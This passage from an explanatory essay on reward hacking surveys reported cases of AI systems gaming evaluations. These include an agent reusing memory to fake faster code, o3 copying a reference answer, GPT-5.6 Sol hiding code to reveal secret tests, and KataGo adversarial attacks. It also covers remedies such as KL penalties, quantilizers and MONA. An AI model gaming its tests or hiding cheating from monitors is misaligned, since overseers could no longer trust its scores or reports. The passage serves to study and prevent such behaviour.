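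A second measure doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the first. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a case from Sakana AI, a company that built an agent to speed up programs for graphics processors. Sakana's test ran a reference program and then the agent's version, and compared their outputs. One supposedly optimised program did no calculation and instead reused memory where the reference program had left the correct answer. Sakana didn't notice, and outside researchers found the trick only after the company had released the agent and its programs. Clearing the memory between the two programs would have exposed the trick, whereas repeating the same test would not.

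Held-out measures can also leak. In December 2025, the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard for customer-service agents hosted at Princeton, withdrew the results for one kind of agent because the agents' file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Developers can also leak a held-out measure gradually by repeatedly keeping whichever version does best on it, which turns the measure into another target.

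### Trying the strategy somewhere else

An evaluator who suspects that a strategy depends on a particular loophole can close the loophole and see whether the strategy still works. Anthropic did this after an improved detector flagged 11 unintended solutions by its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. When the company blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight. Counting all 11 as failures, or all 11 as successes, would have misrepresented what the model could do.

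Pairing a policy with a new partner can also expose its weaknesses. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, a policy trained with copies of itself earned a reward of 240. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a partner trained to expose that policy's weaknesses without simply sabotaging the cooking. With this partner, the reward fell to 4.6. The original score measured how well the policy played with itself, which is only part of playing a cooperative game well.

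### The Go program that lost to a weak player

The most thorough demonstration comes from Go, where winning is the whole aim. KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professional moves, had trained on a vast number of games against itself and was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Like any other player, it could only place stones or pass.

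The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without calculating ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes end the game, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo received no points for a large area that still contained a few of the attacker's stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them before counting.

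Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

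The attacker played Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the technique from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

People had been using KataGo to play and analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these flaws before. Millions of self-play games hadn't exposed them either. The ring attack gives little reason to distrust KataGo's judgement of ordinary positions, where such large rings rarely arise. But it shows that a policy can have an almost perfect record and still make an error that a beginner could avoid after a short explanation.

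As with Eurisko's fleets, whether the attack on KataGo counts as a hack or a discovery depends on the researchers' aim. It was a discovery because they wanted to beat KataGo, but it would have been a hack if they had wanted a strong Go player.

### Can training remove the flaw?

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. A later version of KataGo, given only modest search, won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a defended KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games by capturing rings in a slightly different way. It had earlier won 97.3% at the same setting.

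Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A retrained attacker won up to 92% of games against a version of KataGo with more than twice as much defensive training. A different attacker learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at a moderate search setting.

Another defence used nine rounds of alternating training, in which the attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo then learned to defend against it. KataGo learned to beat nearly every attacker it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games at a moderate search setting. It won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much, so the training had given some protection. The final attacker from the nine rounds did better against deep search, winning 42%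 of its games when KataGo searched more than 65,000 positions per move.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines local patterns on the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program also lost to a ring attack in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, since when a program plays only against copies of itself, little in its training leads it to explore such positions.

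KataGo's defences against the old ring attacks didn't carry over to the new ones, even though a human player could hardly tell the two apart and would find the new ones no harder to stop. Known attacks were much easier to defend against than new ones. Similarly, a check that catches every past hack can miss a new one. Evaluators could look for failures with less effort by searching for difficult situations directly instead of training a new opponent each time, as a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) does, but finding no failure would still not prove that none exists.

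### Asking the agent

An agent's explanation of its strategy could help an evaluator tell a hack from a discovery, and language models, at least, can provide one. When METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor, o3 wrote one that copied the reference program's answer. o3 called this a "cheating route" in a code comment, so anyone who read the comment could classify the strategy without understanding graphics processors.

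Evidence is mixed on how often a monitor can catch hacks by reading a model's written reasoning. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that OpenAI found such a monitor could catch many hacks, while Anthropic found that its monitor missed many. Anthropic's monitor may have missed them because the test hacks were so simple that the model didn't need to write out any reasoning. A commenter on the post expects that current models would probably admit to a hack if pressed. Asking them is worth trying, but if training rewards convincing explanations, the explanation becomes another proxy unless a second model or a person can test its claims.

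KataGo can't explain its moves in words, but it estimates its chance of winning. In the games it lost to the ring attack, that estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The estimate accurately reflected KataGo's calculations, but those calculations were wrong, so it would have misled an evaluator who relied on it.

### Would the designer object?

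If reward hacking is behaviour that the designer would reject once they understood it, an evaluator can describe the strategy to the designer and ask whether they would reject it. This test would have quickly settled the case of the robot hand hovering in front of the camera. It works only if someone understands the strategy well enough to describe it and the designer knows clearly what they wanted.

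In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* described a case in which everyone understood the strategy. In the τ²-bench benchmark, a model acts as an airline's customer-service agent and must follow the airline's written policy. A customer wanted to move his flight, but the policy forbade changes to basic economy tickets like his. It did allow any passenger to change cabin, and it allowed flight changes in higher cabins. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the customer first and then moving his flight. The benchmark marked this solution as a failure because its designers had expected the model to refuse.

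In its announcement, Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but acknowledged that finding a way around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the same model, instead described the behaviour as exploiting loopholes against the policy's apparent intent. It also described a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one.

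The right description depends on why the airline has the rule. If it sells inflexible tickets cheaply to get people who want flexibility to pay more, a customer who pays for the upgrade has done what the airline wanted. The system card mentions that the model could also move the customer back to basic economy afterwards. An airline would have much more reason to object to that, even though each step would still comply with the written policy.

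Anthropic corrected several errors in the airline test, including its handling of these loopholes. Claude Opus 4.5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly tied on the original version, at 70.1% and 70%, but scored 87.8% and 77.4% on the corrected one. The loopholes account for only part of this change. Anthropic also found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent every route to a modification. Asking the designer about this intent before the test would have prevented the dispute.

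### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators can agree on what counts as cheating and still be unsure how capable the agent is. This happened to METR (2026) in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time.

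METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. These are plainly hacks, but METR had to decide how to score them.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
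|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't do the task honestly, when it may only have found cheating easier. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks, as Anthropic did with the 11 BrowseComp problems, would give a better answer, provided the model didn't find new loopholes.

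METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model cheated much less visibly, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

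## What is lost when an agent is kept close to familiar behaviour?

Designers who can't reliably recognise hacks can try to make them unlikely by keeping the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. They pick a base policy, such as a network trained to imitate human players, and limit how far the agent may depart from it to earn more reward. A base policy that imitates experts will give a novel strategy a low probability. Whether the agent can still use that strategy depends on the type of limit and how strict it is.

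### A penalty on unlikely actions

The most common limit is KL regularisation, which subtracts a penalty from the expected reward. For a single decision, let $\pi_0(a)$ be the base policy's probability of taking action $a$, $\pi(a)$ the agent's probability, and $Q(a)$ the expected reward. The agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; b \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the agent shifts probability to actions that the base policy rarely takes. The penalty weight $b$ sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify a given departure from the base policy.

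*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best policy. Add a term $\lambda\left(\sum_a \pi(a) - 1\right)$, which forces the probabilities to sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero:

$$Q(a) - b\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $b$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every action, solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

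$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{Q(a)/b}$$

Suppose a move has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, the figure usually given for move 37, and its expected reward exceeds that of every other move by $\Delta$. The odds that the agent chooses it are then $e^{\Delta/b}$ to 9,999, which are even when $\Delta = b \ln 9{,}999$, or about $9.2b$. If the reward is the chance of winning and the move raises that chance by 5 percentage points, the agent plays it at least half the time only if $b$ is below about 0.0054.

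The agent adopts a hack much more easily than the 5-point improvement if the hack has the same base probability but a larger apparent advantage. The table compares the improvement with a hack that appears to add 50 points, each competing separately against ordinary moves.

| Penalty weight $b$ | Chance of choosing the real improvement | Chance of choosing the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016% | 1.5% |
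| 0.05 | 0.027% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 0.12% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 69% | over 99.9% |

Any penalty weight $b$ that lets the agent use the discovery also lets it use the hack. This matters because improvements in a well-studied game are usually small, whereas a bug can be worth almost any number of points. A plan that needs several unusual moves is even harder to keep. If it takes three moves that each have a base probability of 1 in 10,000, the plan needs an advantage of about $27.6b$ before the agent is as likely to choose it as not.

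The penalty grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity, so it is especially weak against the heavy-tailed errors that can make a high score meaningless. Suppose one base action in a million triggers an error worth 1,000 points. With $b = 1$, an agent that takes such actions 1% of the time gains 10 points on average and incurs a penalty of about 0.08. If one base action in a trillion triggers an error worth a million points, taking such actions 1% of the time gains 10,000 points on average for a penalty of about 0.22. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors.

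### A cap on unlikely actions

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit that no score can override. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her "quantilizer" ranks actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top few per cent of what the base policy would do. A 1% quantilizer keeps the best actions that together make up 1% of the base policy's probability, then chooses among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ of the base policy multiplies the probability of an action by at most $1/q$:

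$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}$$

If the 1-in-10,000 move is the best one available, a 1% quantilizer plays it with probability $0.0001/0.01$, or 1%. The probability is the same whether the move is slightly better than the alternatives or wins the game outright.

The cap also limits harm. If $H(a)$ is the expected harm from an action, and no action has negative harm, then

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,H(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,H(a)$$

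With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, but the same cap therefore applies to discoveries and hacks. To play the rare move half the time, the quantilizer would need $q = 0.0002$, and the guarantee would then allow a disaster once in 200 decisions. MIRI acknowledged that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits of a very capable system as well as its risks.

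Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the agent quantilizes each move separately, the factor of 100 can become 10,000 after two moves and a million after three. Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the factor at 100, but it makes plans with several unusual moves very rare. A plan with two 1-in-10,000 moves has a base probability of 1 in 100 million, so the agent would follow it at most once in a million games.

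Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary RL agent learned to lean until it fell over. Carey built approximate quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the human-controlled runs with the highest proxy scores. They did better than ordinary RL on the true objective in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer, which imitated only the top 1% of runs, was clearly better at hopping than a network that imitated all the human runs, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than that network at the other two tasks, a car-driving problem and video pinball. The quantilizers could favour the better human strategies but could not search for new ones.

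### Stopping to ask

Both limits depend on the base policy being trustworthy in the situation the agent has reached. The base policy is usually only a model of trusted people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent can exploit the difference between the model and those people.

They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, giving more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that people will go on acting as they always have. Another is that they will do so until something unprecedented happens, such as snow in July, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both fit the past equally well, and the second needs only a slightly longer computer program, so the imitator must give it some weight. Once it snows in July, the agent can start maximising reward and incur a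 total KL penalty over its whole life of at most about log(1/w), where w is the weight given to the second hypothesis.

More data about human behaviour barely helps, because it covers only events that have already happened. Some fairly simple events will always be unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues compare them to the unfamiliar road conditions that still cause problems for self-driving cars. The theorem describes an idealised imitator, so they also trained a real language model with a KL penalty. Their results suggest that the effect matters in practice, though they describe the outcome as bad rather than catastrophic. A KL penalty may therefore stop an agent from making a slightly better move in a familiar position while barely restraining it in an unprecedented one.

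Their alternative is a more conservative imitator that gets help from a person when it is uncertain what that person would do. The agent then can't treat the imitator's uncertainty as permission to try something new. If the imitator is confident that no professional would play on the fifth line, the agent still can't play there. If the imitator is uncertain, it gets help from a professional, who will probably recommend a familiar move. Nobody has measured this loss, because the ideal version of the imitator is impossible to compute and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.

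### Comparing where policies lead

A policy can choose nearly the same actions as the base policy and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step is choosing similar actions, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

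They therefore penalise differences in occupancy, meaning how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there, with later visits discounted. To estimate the difference, they train a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the base policy's. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, the average under the new policy of

$$\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

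where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the two policies' occupancies. It rises with the ratio itself, while the KL divergence rises with the ratio's logarithm. If the agent spends half its time on something the base policy does once in 10,000 steps, the ratio is 5,000 but its logarithm is only about 8.5.

The argument for this penalty is that a proxy may track the designer's goal only while the agent's behaviour is familiar. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. But an agent trained to maximise average speed made some cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

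If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Gains are relative to the base policy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under that policy. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true gain is at least half a standard deviation. Raising $\chi^2$ to 4 lowers the bound to −0.25 standard deviations, so the policy might be worse than the base. If the agent spends half its time on the 1-in-10,000 behaviour, $\chi^2$ is about 2,500, and the proxy must rise by about 30 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent does anything the base policy never does.

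Laidlaw and colleagues tested action and occupancy penalties on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the best penalty of each kind. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy reward, no penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
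| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | equivalent to action penalty | not tested |

The penalties prevented the collapse that came from training on the proxy alone, but they reduced performance by widely varying amounts. If training on the true reward shows what was achievable, agents trained with the best occupancy penalty missed about 15% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and glucose tasks, but 79% in the pandemic task. Performance from training on the true reward isn't a strict upper limit, since agents trained with the penalty exceeded it in the tomato task.

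These results are optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to select the best penalty weight. A designer who could measure the true reward that well might train on it instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gave the same advantage to its baseline penalty methods, but not to its own method of correcting the proxy with feedback.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, took a more pessimistic approach, training an agent to maximise its reward under the worst of all the reward functions that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In their experiments this improved worst-case reward, and true reward remained competitive with the earlier method's. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues had undertrained the network that estimates occupancy, so the earlier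 agent still entered situations the base policy rarely or never reached.

Pessimism makes such situations even less attractive, because the base policy provides no evidence about them and the worst reward function can therefore assign them arbitrarily low reward. Liu and colleagues recognise that this can make an agent too cautious and offer a version that considers only weighted combinations of known features, such as speed and commuting time. This version performed best when the true reward depended on those features, but less well when it depended on others.

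### When no penalty weight works

Adjusting the penalty weight helps only if some weight blocks the hack and still allows the improvement. Suppose a safe policy scores 10, a real improvement scores 14 at a distance of 4 from it, and a hack scores 30 at a distance of 5. The improvement beats the safe policy only if the weight is below 1 and beats the hack only if the weight is above 16, so no weight selects the improvement.

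Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four small grid-world tasks. In each task they trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and a policy that pursued the true objective, then checked whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank the true-objective policy above the other two. They tried two divergences and two ways of turning the agents' value estimates into policies, which made 16 combinations across the four tasks. In nine of these, no weight worked in any of the ten runs. In a task with an intermittently absent supervisor, a suitable weight existed in 40% to 100% of runs. They were arguing for a rival method, and because they compared finished policies and didn't train any with the penalty, they may have missed a useful compromise between the three.

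One method tests each new experience by briefly training two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It keeps the experience if the agent's current estimate of future reward is at least as high for the first copy as for the second. In seven simulated tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. A simpler rule that discarded every experience with a surprising reward also lost useful ones and kept the agent from reaching the best policy.

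The method needs some initial experience without hacking, and it can't correct a mistake already in the agent's reward estimate. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't stop the CoastRunners boat if the agent had already learned to value the targets.

### Strong play that stays close to human play

Evidence from games suggests that staying close to human behaviour need not make an agent weak. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with networks trained to imitate human chess and Go players and added a search like AlphaGo's. Earlier research showed that this kind of search approximately maximises expected reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the network's original policy.

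With a moderate pull towards human play, the search made the networks both stronger and more human-like. The network for the strongest chess players in the study predicted their moves 53.2% of the time without search and 54.3% with it. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some of the settings that improved prediction, the network using search also won more than 90% of games against the same network without it. Search probably improved prediction because human players also think ahead. When the pull became too weak, accuracy fell below that of the original networks.

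But Jacob and colleagues compared their agents with pure imitators, which are weaker than the people they copy, rather than with the strongest unrestricted search. They wanted to match good human players, so their results don't show how much strength a superhuman program would lose under the restriction. AlphaGo's search was similarly biased towards human moves, but it still chose move 37.

The evidence from Diplomacy is stronger, because the agents played against people. Seven players compete to control most of the map's 34 supply centres, but they also need to cooperate. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves. An earlier program, DORA, trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

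*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes agents called Diplodocus, which were trained with a KL penalty for diverging from human play. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts, and had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games.

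In Diplomacy, an agent has to be understandable to play well, because it will struggle to cooperate with players who can't interpret its behaviour. In Go, a move can succeed because the opponent doesn't understand it. Even in Diplomacy, Diplodocus chose its own moves with a low penalty for departing from human play, although its planning modelled all the players with a range of penalty weights.

### Does unfamiliar mean dangerous?

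The main objection to all these limits is that distance from familiar behaviour doesn't measure danger. If the base policy gives a brilliant move and a disastrous one the same probability, the penalty for taking either is the same. A harmful habit that the base policy already has is not penalised. Opryshko and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of one task. In both, the agent can collect an unfamiliar bonus of 5 points. The bonus is a hack in one version because collecting it interferes with the agent's real job of pushing a box upwards, but in the other version it doesn't interfere and so isn't a hack.

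One reply is that the designer may have no better guide than familiar behaviour. Carey restates and slightly extends Taylor's proof that, under certain conditions, no other strategy offers a better guarantee than a suitably chosen quantilizer. The base policy must be acceptable on average, and the proxy may overstate an action's true value by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If instead only overstatement is limited, either imitating people or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee. The proof supports quantilizers when the designer knows nothing else about which actions are harmful, but an evaluator who can test or investigate a strategy often knows more.

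Another possible reply, based on Laidlaw and colleagues' argument, is that there is little evidence about how well the proxy works far from the base policy. Average speed predicted short commutes in ordinary traffic, but nobody had checked whether it still would with the on-ramps blocked. This is a good reason to be careful with unfamiliar strategies, but it applies equally to discoveries, so an agent that stays close to the base policy will miss many of them unless someone gathers new evidence. MONA limits how far into the future the rewards used to train each action can come from, without penalising unfamiliar actions as such.

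## How can training prevent cheating that the evaluator cannot see?

Engineers usually patch reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, this assumes that someone can recognise the behaviour as bad, find a repair that doesn't break the agent, and replace the old agent, all before it does serious harm. This process can't start if nobody sees the hack.

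Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare the strategies that people understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Research on better evaluation aims to widen that area, while their method, MONA, changes training so that the agent gains less from strategies outside it.

### Hacks that take more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as whatever the agent does before it next receives a reward or a response it could react to. A step can be a move in a game, a turn in a conversation or an hour of office work.

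Single-step reward hacking is an undesired action that receives a high reward, such as a flattering answer that a user rates above a true one. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy earns a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps. The strategy needs at least two of those steps to work, and neither is enough alone.

Suppose a language model must write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. The model's reward for the program is the share of its own tests that the program passes. It could write the same trivial test ten times, then a useless program that passes it. The useless program would fail proper tests, and the trivial tests are worth little until a program passes them.

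Hacks that span several steps are harder to catch than a single bad action. An early step can weaken the check that a later step has to pass, and an evaluator must consider far more combinations of steps than single steps. A long plan can also gradually take the agent into situations nobody has seen before. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, told Daniel Filan in a 2025 podcast interview that people in such situations may trust the numerical reward more than their own understanding.

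### Rating actions instead of results

The idea of choosing actions by an evaluator's opinion of them goes back at least to 2014, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote *Approval directed agents*, an essay now on the website Arbital. The essay describes an agent that, before each action, estimates how highly a person would rate every option after thinking about it at length. The agent then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

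In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would consider good, which aren't always the moves that win. A move has to look good to both of them, so Arthur can play no better than the weaker of the two would. Christiano hoped to ease this limit by letting Hugh think for hours about a choice that Arthur makes in an instant, or by having Hugh rate how Arthur searches through possible moves instead of the move itself.

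Christiano favours approval-directed agents partly because their failures are easier to notice. If the overseer is too apathetic to rate actions carefully, the agent becomes half-hearted and somebody soon notices, whereas an agent pursuing a badly chosen goal has a reason to hide the problem. This advantage disappears if the overseer approves of actions that conceal the mistake. Christiano also recognises that the overseer may give high ratings to actions they don't understand.

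The ratings also have to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best choice and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests instead rating each choice by how good or bad its outcome would be. If a safe crossing earns 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, crossing has an expected rating of $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$, and Arthur takes the detour.

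An agent might also interfere with the ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. In standard algorithms, an agent gets feedback on an action only by taking it. If the action corrupts the feedback, for example by altering the program that records ratings, the agent receives an inflated rating for that action, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

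Under decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions independently, one to carry out and one to ask the supervisor about. The supervisor gives the rating before the agent acts. Tampering may corrupt some later ratings, but the actions being rated then are no more likely than usual to be tampering, so the inflated ratings don't favour tampering over other actions. Uesato and colleagues combined this with myopic training, which considers only the feedback on the current step, so that later inflated ratings can't reinforce the tampering that caused them.

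### Why a reward for every step is not enough

Researchers also discussed these ideas as "process-based supervision", meaning feedback on how a system works instead of on its results. Lindner told Filan that some people originally used the term for exactly what his team now calls MONA. By 2025, however, process supervision for language models typically meant rewarding each step while still training the model to maximise the sum of those rewards.

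That sum lets the cheating back in. The table gives invented rewards for the programming task, where the evaluator slightly prefers thorough tests.

| | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests, honest but imperfect program | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Ten copies of an easy test, useless program | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary RL trains the test-writing step on the total reward, so it favours the easy tests. The evaluator would have to rate the thorough tests more than 0.4 higher than the easy ones to reverse this, and an evaluator who hasn't noticed the hack has no reason to do so. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that rewarding each step in this way encourages a process that looks good and achieves a high final reward. This may only make the bad process harder to detect.

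One of the researchers makes the same distinction in a comment on a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*. The comment separates the choice of giving feedback on the process or the outcome from the choice of whether later rewards reinforce earlier actions. MONA's main change is to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions.

### One training update under each method

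In state $s_i$, ordinary RL aims for the action $a$ with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big] \Big)$$

MONA drops the later rewards and puts the evaluator's judgement in their place:

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

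Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the non-myopic approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The evaluator may think as far ahead as they like but must not look at what the action led to. Otherwise they could include the later reward in their approval of the earlier step.

Both of the team's language-model experiments used a policy-gradient method, which trains a network by changing its weights $\theta$ after an episode. For each action $a_i$, the change is proportional to

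$$(G_i - b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Moving the weights along the gradient on the right makes the action more likely. $G_i$ is the credit the action receives, and $b_i$ is a baseline, roughly the credit expected in that situation. The update makes an action more likely if its credit is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

Take the two episodes in the table, with no discounting and with the average of the two credits as the baseline for writing tests.

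| | Credit for thorough tests | Credit for easy tests | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.69 | 1.08 | 0.885 | Easy tests become more likely |
| MONA | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.085 | Thorough tests become more likely |

The easy tests finish 0.195 above the baseline under ordinary RL and 0.005 below it under MONA. No later reward follows the coding step, so both methods treat it identically and reinforce programs that pass whatever tests the model wrote. To implement MONA, Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval if the reward doesn't already include it, and then run the usual update.

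A myopically trained agent can still carry out long plans. A language model trained only to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph, and an agent can learn to take useful early steps because an evaluator approved of them. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward" and contrast it with "foresight-via-optimization", which ordinary RL gets from later rewards.

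The evaluator can make mistakes without ruining the agent. In a comment under the post, someone who helped develop MONA gives the example of an agent that books a restaurant table. An inattentive evaluator might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page, but can approve going back at the next step. The commenter expects an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

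### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem using a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Nodes called utilities represent the rewards used to train a particular decision. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a part of the diagram if it could gain more utility by controlling that part directly. Everitt and colleagues had shown that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision through that part to a utility.

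Theorem 3.1 concerns the choice of an action $a_i$. The symbol $s_i$ now stands for the first state that the action affects. Under ordinary RL, the agent has such an incentive for every state from $s_i$ to $s_T$ and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the first state, $s_i$, and the two rewards for the action itself, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. It doesn't extend to any state or reward from step $i+1$ onwards.

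The proof follows the arrows. In ordinary RL, every later reward $r_j$ is a utility for the current decision, and a chain leads to it:

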